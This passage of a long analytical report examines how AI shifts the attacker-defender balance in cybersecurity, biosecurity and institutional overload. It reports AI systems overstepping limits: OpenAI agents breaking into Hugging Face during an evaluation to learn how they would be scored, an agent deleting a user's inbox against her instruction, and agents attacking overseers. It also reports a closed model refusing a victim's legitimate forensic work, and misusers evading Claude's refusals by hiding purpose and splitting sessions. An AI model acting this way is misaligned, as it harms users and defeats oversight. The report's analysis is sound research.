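A month before Z.ai's announcement, another leading Chinese model had done much worse. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It produced no complete exploit for any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, whereas the strongest models averaged 20 (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). It scored 32% for partial progress, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2.

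A model that succeeded as often as GLM-5.3 did in Anthropic's tests would fail on all 41 less than 0.5% of the time. So the difference between the two Chinese models is probably real, though the testers may have set up their experiments differently.

The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so it can sometimes complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network once somebody has given it a way in.

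The simulated network had no defenders and no security software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The test therefore measures what an attacker could do against an organisation that isn't monitoring its network, such as Lohn's small firms with no security staff. It doesn't show how an attack would go if the defender had its own AI agent, which is the case Barak's argument depends on.

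The institutes also switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability. The public therefore gets less from those models than the results suggest, but someone who downloads Kimi K3 gets everything the testers had.

### What defenders have done with the same tools

Z.ai responds to worries about misuse by saying that its model helps people protect themselves. In August it said that GLM-5.3 had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high severity, according to Axios. That was six weeks before Anthropic published its tests, so Z.ai wasn't responding to them. Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan people's code, and the low cost of open-weight models could make such scanning cheaper for many companies, according to an article on traeai.

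Fasano and colleagues say that defenders in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model, to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a similar model.

Both companies are counting flaws found, but finding a flaw protects nobody until the maker has written a patch and users have installed it. We would most like to know what share of the flaws were fixed before GLM-5.3 became public. A high share would mean the four-month head start did a great deal of good, while a low share would mean thousands of known flaws were still unfixed at the start of September, when a free tool could find many of them again.

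The counts also depend on who is looking for flaws. Glasswing's members could concentrate on software that nearly everyone uses, where one patch protects millions of people. With an open-weight model, people can check programs that no large company has a reason to check, such as the code behind a town's parking system. Wide access probably helps defenders most with such programs, but only if someone in the town runs the scan.

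Criminals get a broad benefit too. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task, such as writing exploits, holds back most of the criminal economy. A private agent can help with many of the other tasks involved, with no supplier watching what it does. If he is right, tests like ExploitBench miss much of what attackers gain, and much of what defenders gain in their routine work.

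### Who benefits from each conclusion

Anthropic sells closed models and is considering a stock market flotation, as Tom's Hardware notes. A finding that a free competitor is dangerous could bring Anthropic customers and encourage governments to restrict the competitor. Anthropic also makes GLM-5.3 look strong by comparing it with Mythos Preview, which is famous but no longer Anthropic's best model.

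The central result nevertheless looks sound. CAISI, which doesn't sell AI, had reached a similar view twelve days earlier, and Z.ai thought the model's hacking skills serious enough to delay the release. Anthropic's commercial interest is more of a reason for caution about what it infers from the tests, such as that lax safeguards "significantly increase" what malicious people can do. A model that many people can run without safeguards is more useful to criminals than one that refuses them, but the tests didn't measure how many criminals lacked such help before or how much defenders gained.

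Z.ai has the opposite interest, since it wants companies to adopt its model. OpenAI's interest is less clear. It signed the July letter against restricting open-weight models, but in August its president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models whose cyber skills are close to the best, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

The full GLM-5.3 also takes too much computing power to run on a laptop. The experiment that cost $20.40 at Z.ai's rental prices used the smaller version.

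### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents built on a closed model broke into Hugging Face, the model library, while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated with OpenAI's permission and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI believed it had isolated them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation would score them.

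Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. While investigating, Hugging Face reportedly turned to an open-weight model after a closed model refused part of the work.

If so, the refusal is easy to understand. Someone investigating a break-in has to read the intruder's code and work out what it was for, and an attacker might ask for the same help. A filter strict enough to stop attackers will sometimes stop the victim too, and the victim is usually in more of a hurry. Hugging Face's staff could use an open-weight model without a supplier's approval.

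This case shows why defenders want such models, but not how often such cases occur. Hugging Face has expert staff and plenty of computing power, which most victims lack. A supplier could also solve the problem by vetting defenders in advance and giving them a model with fewer refusals, as Anthropic does with Mythos.

The attack also weakens the idea that closed models keep dangerous skills away from the public. The agents ran on OpenAI's own systems rather than on downloaded models, and the company's attempt to isolate them failed.

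### Why pathogens may be different

Much of the defender's advantage in software comes from how easily people can copy a fix. Once a company has written a patch, sending it to a million computers costs almost nothing. Vaccines can't be distributed this way. A person's own AI may be able to design one, but people must still test it, manufacture it and inject it into billions of arms while the pathogen spreads by copying itself.

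In the formula, p would be close to zero for the first months of an outbreak. If infections double every five days and a vaccine takes 100 days, one infection could go through 20 doublings and become about a million before anybody gets the first dose. Real outbreaks slow down as people stay at home or become immune, but staying at home is expensive, and Covid showed that a society may need to do it for a long time.

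Defences against biological attacks are also harder to test than software. A company can repeatedly attack a copy of its own software and fix whatever breaks, but a health ministry can't release a dangerous pathogen to find the gaps in a country's defences. The harm is also harder to reverse, because deaths are permanent, while a hospital can restore lost files from a backup.

Other differences favour the defender. Barak notes that an attacker using a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon has to obtain materials, make the weapon and deliver it, all without anyone noticing. Cyberattackers can skip most of this, which may be why cyberattacks happen all the time and attacks with these other weapons are very rare. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a million-fold without any visible rise in biological attacks. This is reassuring about cheap technology in general,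 but reading a genome is very different from building a pathogen.

Of these weapons, Barak thinks biological ones may depend most on information, because many people could get hold of the materials and equipment. He is less sure about the balance between attackers and defenders here than in software. He would like governments to screen orders for synthetic DNA, detect outbreaks earlier, stock better protective equipment and prepare to make vaccines quickly.

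Several of these measures avoid the problem in the software model, where defenders have to find each flaw separately. A good mask, for example, works against a virus nobody has identified. These defences also help against natural pandemics, so they would be worth having even if no one ever attacked. But somebody has to manufacture and distribute them, and better AI doesn't make that happen automatically.

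Barak expects open-weight models to keep improving until restrictions can no longer keep biological advice from everyone who wants it. He sees refusals by AI models as a way to gain time to build these defences. Under wide access, delaying the release of a dangerous biological capability by even a few months could therefore be more useful than the same delay in software, provided that governments use the time to build them.

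## How much does AI add to what one malicious person can do?

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much AI adds to what a person could do with the other means available. The model of expected attacks left this amount open. To measure it, researchers give two similar groups the same task, let only one group use AI, and compare the results.

### Compared with what?

The measured effect of AI depends heavily on what the comparison group may use. Suppose 100 people attempt a task in each of four conditions. None succeed without help, 20 succeed with the internet, 24 succeed with the internet and a chatbot that anyone can already download, and 25 succeed with the internet and a new chatbot. The new chatbot's maker could truthfully say that it adds 25 successes compared with no help, five compared with the internet alone, or one compared with the internet and the existing chatbot.

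The figure of 25 includes what people could have learned from a search engine and a few videos. Anyone who can use a chatbot can use those too, so five is the better measure of what AI as a whole adds. The figure of one is useful only for deciding whether to release the new chatbot when the older chatbot is already public.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes a narrower comparison, between two AI models. Before releasing its model Beam, the company asked novices to plan how to reconstruct a virus, some with Beam and some with the open-weight model Kimi K3. It concluded that Beam did not help them materially more than Kimi K3, but acknowledges that the study was too small for statistical significance and that nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

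Comparing a new model only with the last one suits a release decision, but if every developer does this, a large total increase can go unnoticed. Five models in a row that each raise the success rate by 20% over the last would multiply it by about 2.5. Somebody has to keep comparing new models with what people can do using the internet alone.

### Answers on a computer

AI helps novices a lot when the whole task can be done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult questions and design problems related to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken.

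The models often did better alone than when novices used them. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that on one test of how to fix failed virus experiments, leading experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55 to 61% by themselves. Novices who learned to use the models well might therefore gain much more. About nine in ten participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted, despite the models' safeguards.

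Earlier studies of attack planning found a much smaller effect from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI study of GPT-4 with 100 participants and an exercise by the think tank RAND. Neither found a statistically significant improvement over using the internet alone. Both used older models, and a plan for an attack is harder to get right than the answer to a test question.

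### 153 novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI also helps people with practical work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

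The researchers randomly assigned people to two groups. One group of 76 could use search engines, textbooks and videos, and could read online forums but not post on them. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks. Far fewer did so than anyone had expected.

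| Share completing the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by specialists and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

AI did not detectably change how many people finished, but it did seem to help them make progress. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Across the tasks, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

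Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore moderately reduce a novice's chance of success or more than double it. In the model of expected attacks, multiplying ability by 1.4 would also multiply the number of successful attacks by 1.4, much less than the hundredfold increase used there as an illustration.

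The trial could easily have missed a real effect on the core sequence. If AI had doubled a novice's odds of completing it, the researchers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the increase. If AI had tripled the odds, they would have had a 73% chance.

The trial was also easier than a real project. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous job. So even the nine who completed the core tasks did not show that they could set up a laboratory and make a virus by themselves.

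### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Whether newer models would do better depends on why the novices failed. They may have lacked tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people gain from doing experiments rather than reading about them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a tool or what healthy cells look like.

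Another possible reason is that the AI was often wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found frequent incorrect advice, including about which materials to use. It reports that 2026 models give more accurate advice. If bad advice was the main obstacle, the trial's result is already out of date.

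Better advice on paper might still not produce better laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from the view that an untrained person more often lacks skill than knowledge. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection.

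Hong's trial partly supports each side. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells without a teacher, well above what the researchers had expected. But about 93% of that group failed to complete the core tasks, despite having 39 four-hour sessions and unlimited attempts.

A new trial would be the best way to find out, but no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have been published. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. One of the people who ran the 2025 trial writes in a METR post (2026) that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Developers released four leading models while it was running. According to the same post, the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat, but trials can underestimate what people will do once they have learned to use AI well.

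### People who already have training

A trial of novices is weak evidence of how much AI would help a malicious biologist. The review of AI and biosecurity suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise a bad answer. However, nobody appears to have tested this with trained people in a laboratory.

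A smaller proportional gain could matter as much for trained people. Suppose 1,000 novices want to carry out an attack, and AI raises each one's chance of success fourfold, from 0.01% to 0.04%. That adds 0.3 expected successful attacks. If ten trained people want to do the same, and AI raises each one's chance by two-fifths, from 5% to 7%, that adds 0.2. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a large proportional gain for novices is neither necessary nor sufficient for a serious increase in danger.

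Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates worked on protocols for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. None of the plans was fully viable. This is much clearer evidence of uplift than the laboratory trial provided, but it covers only planning, not practical work.

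### Who checks the developers?

Developers have become less confident that their models add little to what a malicious person can do. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), tests clearly showed that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a skilled person with dangerous biological research. The company says it can no longer rule this out for its current models, and it has restricted them more tightly as a precaution.

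Failing to rule out a danger is not the same as finding one. Anthropic and Reflection were also both reporting on their own products. Reflection has a commercial reason to find little added risk. So does Anthropic, which wants its models cleared for sale, but it also gains from worries about open-weight models because it sells closed ones.

Many outside checks depend partly on the industry's money. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped to fund Hong's trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The trial's funders had no authority over its design, and the researchers registered their main measure of success before they began, which made it harder for anyone to adjust the result afterwards.

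Timing is another difficulty. METR notes that developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deciding how to release it, while a thorough trial takes months. If results arrive after release, the developer can still tighten safeguards on a closed model, but not on downloaded copies of an open-weight one.

### What Anthropic caught

Records of misuse show what people try to do with AI outside experiments. Anthropic's report covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases rather than typical ones.

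| Who was involved | What AI did for them | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| One French-speaking political activist | Helped break into organisations and build a database | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets, and a public service for looking up a movement's supporters by name |
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Searched for stolen passwords and copied data | Theft of millions of payment card records from one company |
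| Chinese-speaking hackers, two of them undergraduates | Looked for software flaws, even while the hackers were away | Theft of student data from an education company |
| A Chinese app studio | Wrote messages for more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps | Conversations with at least 25,000 users in two weeks |
| A weapons group in northern Yemen | Wrote guidance software | A test rocket that appears to have failed |
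| Scientists working on dangerous viruses and toxins | Drafted grant applications, planned studies and analysed data | No reported attack |

The activist comes closest to the lone individual whom opponents of wide access fear. One person spent a month doing work that would previously have needed a team, using stolen credentials for access that other customers had paid for. The database combined tens of millions of rows of personal information. This seriously harmed the people in it, but the harm was far from mass killing.

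By contrast, the people in the biological cases were working scientists, several of them in state-supported programmes, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant any harm. In one case, a researcher planning work on bird flu could use only Anthropic's weakest models because of safety filters, and these models provided mostly clerical help. In another, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. In 30 days of activity, Anthropic also found about 35 research efforts linked to adversarial states, most of them ordinary civilian science.

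These cases show that trained people want AI's help with research that could be used for good or harm, and will hide their location to get it. They don't show how much more dangerous AI's help made the research, and Anthropic doesn't present them as signs of an imminent biological attack.

### What the reports leave out

Anthropic can report only what it noticed on its own service. Careless people are easier to catch, so the cases it reports may make misusers look less competent than they are. But a company looking for striking examples will pass over the many people whose plans failed, which may have the opposite effect. Someone who runs an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 on their own machines leaves no record with a supplier.

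Even an operation that Anthropic has found may continue elsewhere. The operator of a platform serving virologists regained access within days of a ban, then changed the software to send biological questions to models that refused less often. The group in Yemen had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

Other organisations have confirmed parts of Anthropic's account of who did what. Microsoft had separately described the hotel wifi attacks used by one Russian espionage group, and the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner helped to identify the people behind a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. But none of these cases has a comparison group that did the same thing without AI, so this work does not test the claim that AI made the difference.

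Reports of activity can also be a poor guide to harm. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles on about 70 false news sites. AI had made propaganda easier to produce, but attracting readers was still hard, and most of the content that Anthropic examined drew little visible interest.

### Cheaper crimes and new ones

Most of the recorded crimes were already possible without AI. People have long stolen passwords, spied on governments and invented romantic partners online. Anthropic says that none of the hacking operations depended on an entirely new kind of technique. AI mainly reduced the labour involved.

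The dating apps show how large that reduction can be. Their AI characters sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. A person who worked 80 hours in that time and wrote one message a minute would send 4,800, so the studio would have needed about 490 people to match the AI characters. It still hired some real people for live video calls, which Claude could not make.

A large enough fall in cost can make a crime worth committing for the first time. If a swindler gains $3 from the average target and spends $5 worth of time on each, the scheme loses money. If AI cuts the cost to 50 cents, the same scheme becomes profitable, and people who weren't worth cheating before become targets.

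AI can also let someone commit an old type of crime that they could not have committed before. The activist could not have hired a team of programmers, so the cheaper labour AI provided gave them a new ability. Anthropic's cases show this happening in hacking, but neither those cases nor Hong's trial shows it with biological weapons.

### Materials, skill, helpers and motive

A person who wants to cause mass harm still needs materials. Some biological materials are easy to get, and basic laboratory kits cost a few hundred dollars online, according to Hindustan Times. Others, such as synthetic DNA, are easier to control. The United States has introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA to deter bioterrorism, according to an article in *Science* listed by Homeland Security Newswire.

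Agents can help someone buy things that the agents cannot produce. In another of Anthropic's cases, a purchasing manager in Moscow used Claude to find foreign suppliers and write enquiries that hid the real customers. Claude and other automated tools also compared prices and kept records. Each request looked like ordinary office work, which made the scheme hard to detect. An agent could therefore weaken controls that depend on sellers noticing a suspicious buyer, but it could not get past a seller who checks the buyer's identity properly.

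Practical skill may matter less as laboratories automate. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. A user can get results without knowing how to do the work by hand. But people built the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, restocked supplies and dealt with some equipment failures. AutoDNA has handled only DNA and related molecules, not living cells, and its creators have not tested whether a novice could do anything dangerous with it.

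AI agents have done the most to reduce the need for human helpers. The group in Yemen gave several copies of Claude different jobs, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Claude refused many requests, but the group got round some refusals by hiding the software's purpose and splitting the work into separate sessions. A closed model's provider can still notice the pattern and report it, as a suspicious employee might, but nobody is watching when an open-weight model runs on a private machine.

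By making attacks easier to carry out, AI could increase the number of people willing to attack even if no one became more hateful. Hong's 153 participants were paid for their time, but 25 dropped out or missed too many sessions. Someone with a passing grievance might also give up during months of difficult work. If AI reduced that work to a weekend, a much weaker motive could be enough.

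## What happens when many people's agents act at once?

Most people who use agents don't want to hurt anyone, but together they can still overwhelm an institution, like the imaginary claims office that fell behind once filing cost almost nothing. Several real institutions have had similar trouble since 2025. Agents have also done damage by accident, and agents serving different people can affect one another in ways none of their users chose.

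### Bug reports at curl and Linux

Maintainers of free software have described the overload in most detail, because they work in public and count what they receive. One of their projects is curl, a program that transfers data over the internet. Perhaps thirty billion copies run in phones, cars, televisions and online services, and a small team checks every report of a security flaw.

During 2025 many of those reports were AI-written junk. In the spring of 2026 they became good, which was harder on the team. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads it, says in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that 15 to 16% of reports now describe a real vulnerability, at least as high a share as before AI, and that many others identify an ordinary bug. By May the team was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, 2026, *The pressure*). On one Thursday it received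 18 reports within 24 hours, as many as it had received in two months two years earlier (Stenberg, 2026, *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*).

The team can close a false report once it has shown the claim to be wrong. For a real flaw, it also has to judge the severity, write a patch, work out when the mistake entered the code and publish an explanation. At one report a day, a 15% confirmation rate means about one confirmed flaw a week. Stenberg was already working 50-hour weeks, with more hours late at night, and he wrote that his wife had raised concerns about his work for the first time.

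The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, has seen the same change. Its security list received two or three reports a week around 2024, then about ten a week, though most of the increase was junk. In early 2026 it received five to ten a day, and most were correct, according to wtarreau's *Significant raise of reports* (2026). Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* reports nearly 2,000 flaws found per release, up from about 500. The number rose because people are finding more flaws, not because programmers are creating more.

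Google has had more trouble with the quality of submissions. On 1 October 2026 it stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products until the end of the year because the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. Google pays for valid reports, so people have a reason to submit weak ones in case they are accepted. Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its products in March 2026 and 966 in September, according to the same article. A team like curl's doesn't have the money to increase its fixes twelvefold in six months, as Microsoft did.

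### Courts and a public consultation

For two decades, people without a lawyer brought about 11% of civil cases in US federal courts, leaving aside prisoners. Shah and Levy (2026) found in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* that this share reached 16.8% in 2025. The number of suits they filed rose by about half, from 27,370 in 2023 to 41,490 in 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026).

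Everyone gained access to chatbots at the same time, so Shah and Levy had no comparison group and don't claim to prove that AI caused the rise. But the circumstantial evidence is good. The increase is concentrated in cases that mainly require a well-organised written account, such as consumer credit disputes and civil rights complaints, and is nearly absent from patent and securities cases. A detector found AI-written text in 1% of sampled complaints from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. It wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT.

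The new cases seem to be no worse than the old ones, but they are no more successful, according to MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. They do take up more of the courts' time. By mid-2025, cases without a lawyer were generating 158% more docket entries (motions, responses, orders and so on) per court in their first 180 days than before AI. The other side also has to respond, and usually pays a lawyer to do it. Employment suits by people without lawyers rose 49% in 2025, according to Strom's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (2026).

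Judges have more to read and no easy way to get help, since only Congress can create more judgeships. Patrick Schiltz, chief judge of the federal court in Minnesota, calls the surge "an existential threat to the federal courts", according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*, but the figures don't yet show a threat that serious. Some of the plaintiffs presumably have good claims that they could not have brought before.

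A flood of public comments in southern California is weaker evidence about ordinary users. The region's air-quality agency usually receives fewer than ten comments on an item. In June 2025 it received more than 20,000 opposing proposed clean-heating rules, and its board voted 7 to 5 to reject the rules, Canary Media reports. The agency contacted about 175 of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three said they had not sent anything, according to Planning, the magazine of American city planners. The agency never established that AI wrote the comments. Government Technology traces them to one organised campaign, which used an advocacy platform called CiviClick to reach more than half a million people. If the messages were false, the case mostly shows what a well-funded interest can do with such tools and is only slight evidence of what happens when everybody has them.

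### A company that doubled its output of code

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. He measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, normally reviewed by a colleague before they take effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

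| Measure | Before the order | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
| Share on which a human reviewer commented | About 39% | About 21% |

AI probably did not cause the whole increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same months and put AI's contribution at 1.46 times the earlier output. The company's total volume tripled, partly because more people were writing code, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests, and the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

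The share of code changes with no human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of changes tripled, so roughly nine times as many changes went unchecked by a person. This has done no visible harm. Developers later reversed about the same share of changes as before, which He and colleagues take as evidence that quality did not drop suddenly. But reversals are a crude measure and would miss hidden flaws or code that slowly becomes impossible to maintain. The company also gave its staff unlimited AI tools and encouragement, so few other companies are likely to have gained as much.

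AI-generated code can be slower to review as well as more plentiful. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Using AI to review code doesn't seem to solve the problem of volume. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers, nearly all of whom had some experience of AI in reviews, and found no support for the idea that it does. Interviews suggested that people turn to AI review because they already have too much to read.

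### A deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected her main email account to OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on their own computers. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she agreed. It deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026), though Goldman (2026) says it deleted her entire inbox. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and shut down every process. The agent later wrote that it had violated her instruction and would not do so again, IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports.

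The promise gave little assurance, because the fault was in how the agent stored its instructions. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the record of a long job exceeds that limit, the surrounding software replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. Yue said that her instruction had disappeared during compaction, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*. The agent had worked well for weeks on a smaller test inbox, which may have been too small to trigger compaction.

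A careful user can therefore test an agent and still miss a fault that appears only with more data. Approval rules are also safer when they are enforced outside the model. If the mail program had required a click from Yue before deleting anything, it would not have mattered what the summary left out.

We can't learn from a database of incidents how often this happens, because it leaves out the agents that ran without trouble. But even a low rate would produce many accidents. Suppose ten million people use an agent every day, and each day one agent in 10,000 destroys something important. That would be 1,000 accidents a day. Each would be miserable for its victim, much like losing a laptop, but backups would fix most of the damage. A large number of accidents isn't enough to cause a catastrophe if each one stays within one person's accounts.

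### Collusion, escalation and shared mistakes

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) divides the ways groups of agents can fail into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when their goals are compatible but they get in each other's way. In one case study, AI drivers fail to coordinate with partners they haven't trained with. Conflict and collusion are harder to fix, because each agent may be doing exactly what its user wants.

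Agents could collude on prices without exchanging a message. Suppose two shops sell the same candle, which costs $6 to make, and 100 customers a week buy from whichever is cheaper. If both charge $10, each sells 50 candles and makes $200. A shop that cuts its price to $9 takes all the customers and makes $300 a week until its rival matches the cut, after which each makes $150. If the rival is a person who checks prices once a week, the first shop gains $100 before the other reacts. If the rival is an agent that checks every hour, the first shop gains about 60 cents, then makes $50 a week less than before. So two agents that each maximise their owner's profit would leave the price at $10.

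This is much harder to sustain with a thousand sellers. If one seller cut its price and had enough stock, it could take customers from the 999 others during that hour, and might earn more from them than it would lose over several months of lower prices. Wide access gives some protection here, provided that it produces many independent sellers.

Hiring shows how conflict can escalate. Applications on LinkedIn rose more than 45% in a year, to 11,000 a minute, partly because of AI tools, according to The Star's *AI sludge has entered the job search* (2025). Katie Tanner, a consultant in Utah, received more than 1,200 applications for one remote job within days and was still going through them three months later. Employers use AI to filter applications, and applicants respond by sending more. The head of Greenhouse, which makes hiring software, calls this an "AI doom loop", according to Fortune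 (2025). If everyone applies for twice as many jobs and the number of jobs stays the same, each application is half as likely to succeed and nobody is better off, but anyone who goes back to sending fewer falls behind.

Agents can also make the same mistake because they run on the same model. Software maintainers have already seen a mild version of this. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May 2026 of "different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). A thousand people using one model may find few more bugs than ten people would, while sending maintainers a hundred times as many reports.

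Shared blind spots are more worrying than duplicate discoveries. Suppose AI-written code contains 100 serious mistakes. One reviewer catches nine in ten, and a second, independent reviewer catches nine in ten of the rest, so one mistake remains. If both reviewers run on the same model and miss the same mistakes, ten remain. This matters for firms like the one He and colleagues studied, where AI now writes about 90% of code changes and reviews most of them.

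A fault in a shared model could also affect all its users on the same day. If the accidents in the example of ten million agents all came from faulty updates to one model, rather than from separate bad luck, the average number could be the same. But there might be no accidents for 27 years, and then ten million people would lose their data within hours. Backups and help desks that can handle 1,000 victims a day would be overwhelmed. People who run their own copies of an open-weight model decide for themselves when to update, so a bad release would be less likely to reach them all at once.

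Agents running on the same model can behave differently. In July's attack on Hugging Face, roughly 500 of OpenAI's agents did not join in. Differences in their instructions and in what they had read so far may be enough to make copies diverge.

### What institutions have tried

Most of these responses are less than a year old, and curl has tried more of them than anyone else here.

| Response | Who tried it | What happened |
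|---|---|---|
| Ask people to declare AI use | curl | They stopped admitting it after three or four reports |
| Ban people who send AI reports | curl | They could open new accounts the next day |
| Stop paying for reports | curl | Junk faded, but the total doubled |
| Close to reports for a month | curl | The team recovered, then the flood resumed |
| Add staff | Linux kernel | More people to check reports, but still daily duplicates |
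| Charge a fee ($405) | US federal courts | Suits without a lawyer rose by half in two years |
| Let AI do the reviewing | The company in He and colleagues' study | Work kept moving, with less human attention |

LWN, a news site for Linux developers, described the first two and added that publicly shaming people helped a little. It is unclear how much ending payments improved the reports to curl, because reports to Linux improved at about the same time, which suggests that the AI tools had improved.

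A fee deters people only if it is large compared with what they hope to gain. A fee worked in the imaginary claims office because most claims there were small. A federal lawsuit between residents of different states has to involve more than $75,000, so the $405 filing fee is a small price for a chance of winning, and people who can't afford it can ask the court to waive it. Small fees might work much better against bulk job applications or public comments, because each extra one is worth very little to the sender.

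Identity checks would have exposed any comments sent in the names of people in southern California who never wrote them, and the agency there is considering some form of human verification. But such checks would not limit real people whose agents write a great deal, and they could keep out useful strangers. Most of curl's reports come from first-time reporters, many of them using pseudonyms, and Stenberg says a reporter's identity makes no difference to whether the flaw is real.

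Making senders do more of the work looks more promising. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code, now rejects reports that lack a working demonstration of the flaw, and Stenberg asks people to include a patch. A demonstration filters out imaginary flaws, but the team still has to deal with all the real ones. Patches need checking too. TechRadar reports that when security researchers at 1Password tested AI-written fixes in August 2026, 49.3% left at least one way to exploit the flaw, and only about a quarter fixed it cleanly. The results improved when the AI had good background information.

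Agents that supervise other agents can also become targets. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* includes a case study of agents that attacked their overseers without being prompted to.

Liability has been tested the least. According to ArentFox Schiff, a growing number of courts warn people without lawyers that using generative AI could expose them to penalties. The threat of penalties may discourage invented citations, but it can't reduce a backlog of valid claims without punishing people who did nothing wrong, and it might scare off those who most need help.

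### From overload to catastrophe

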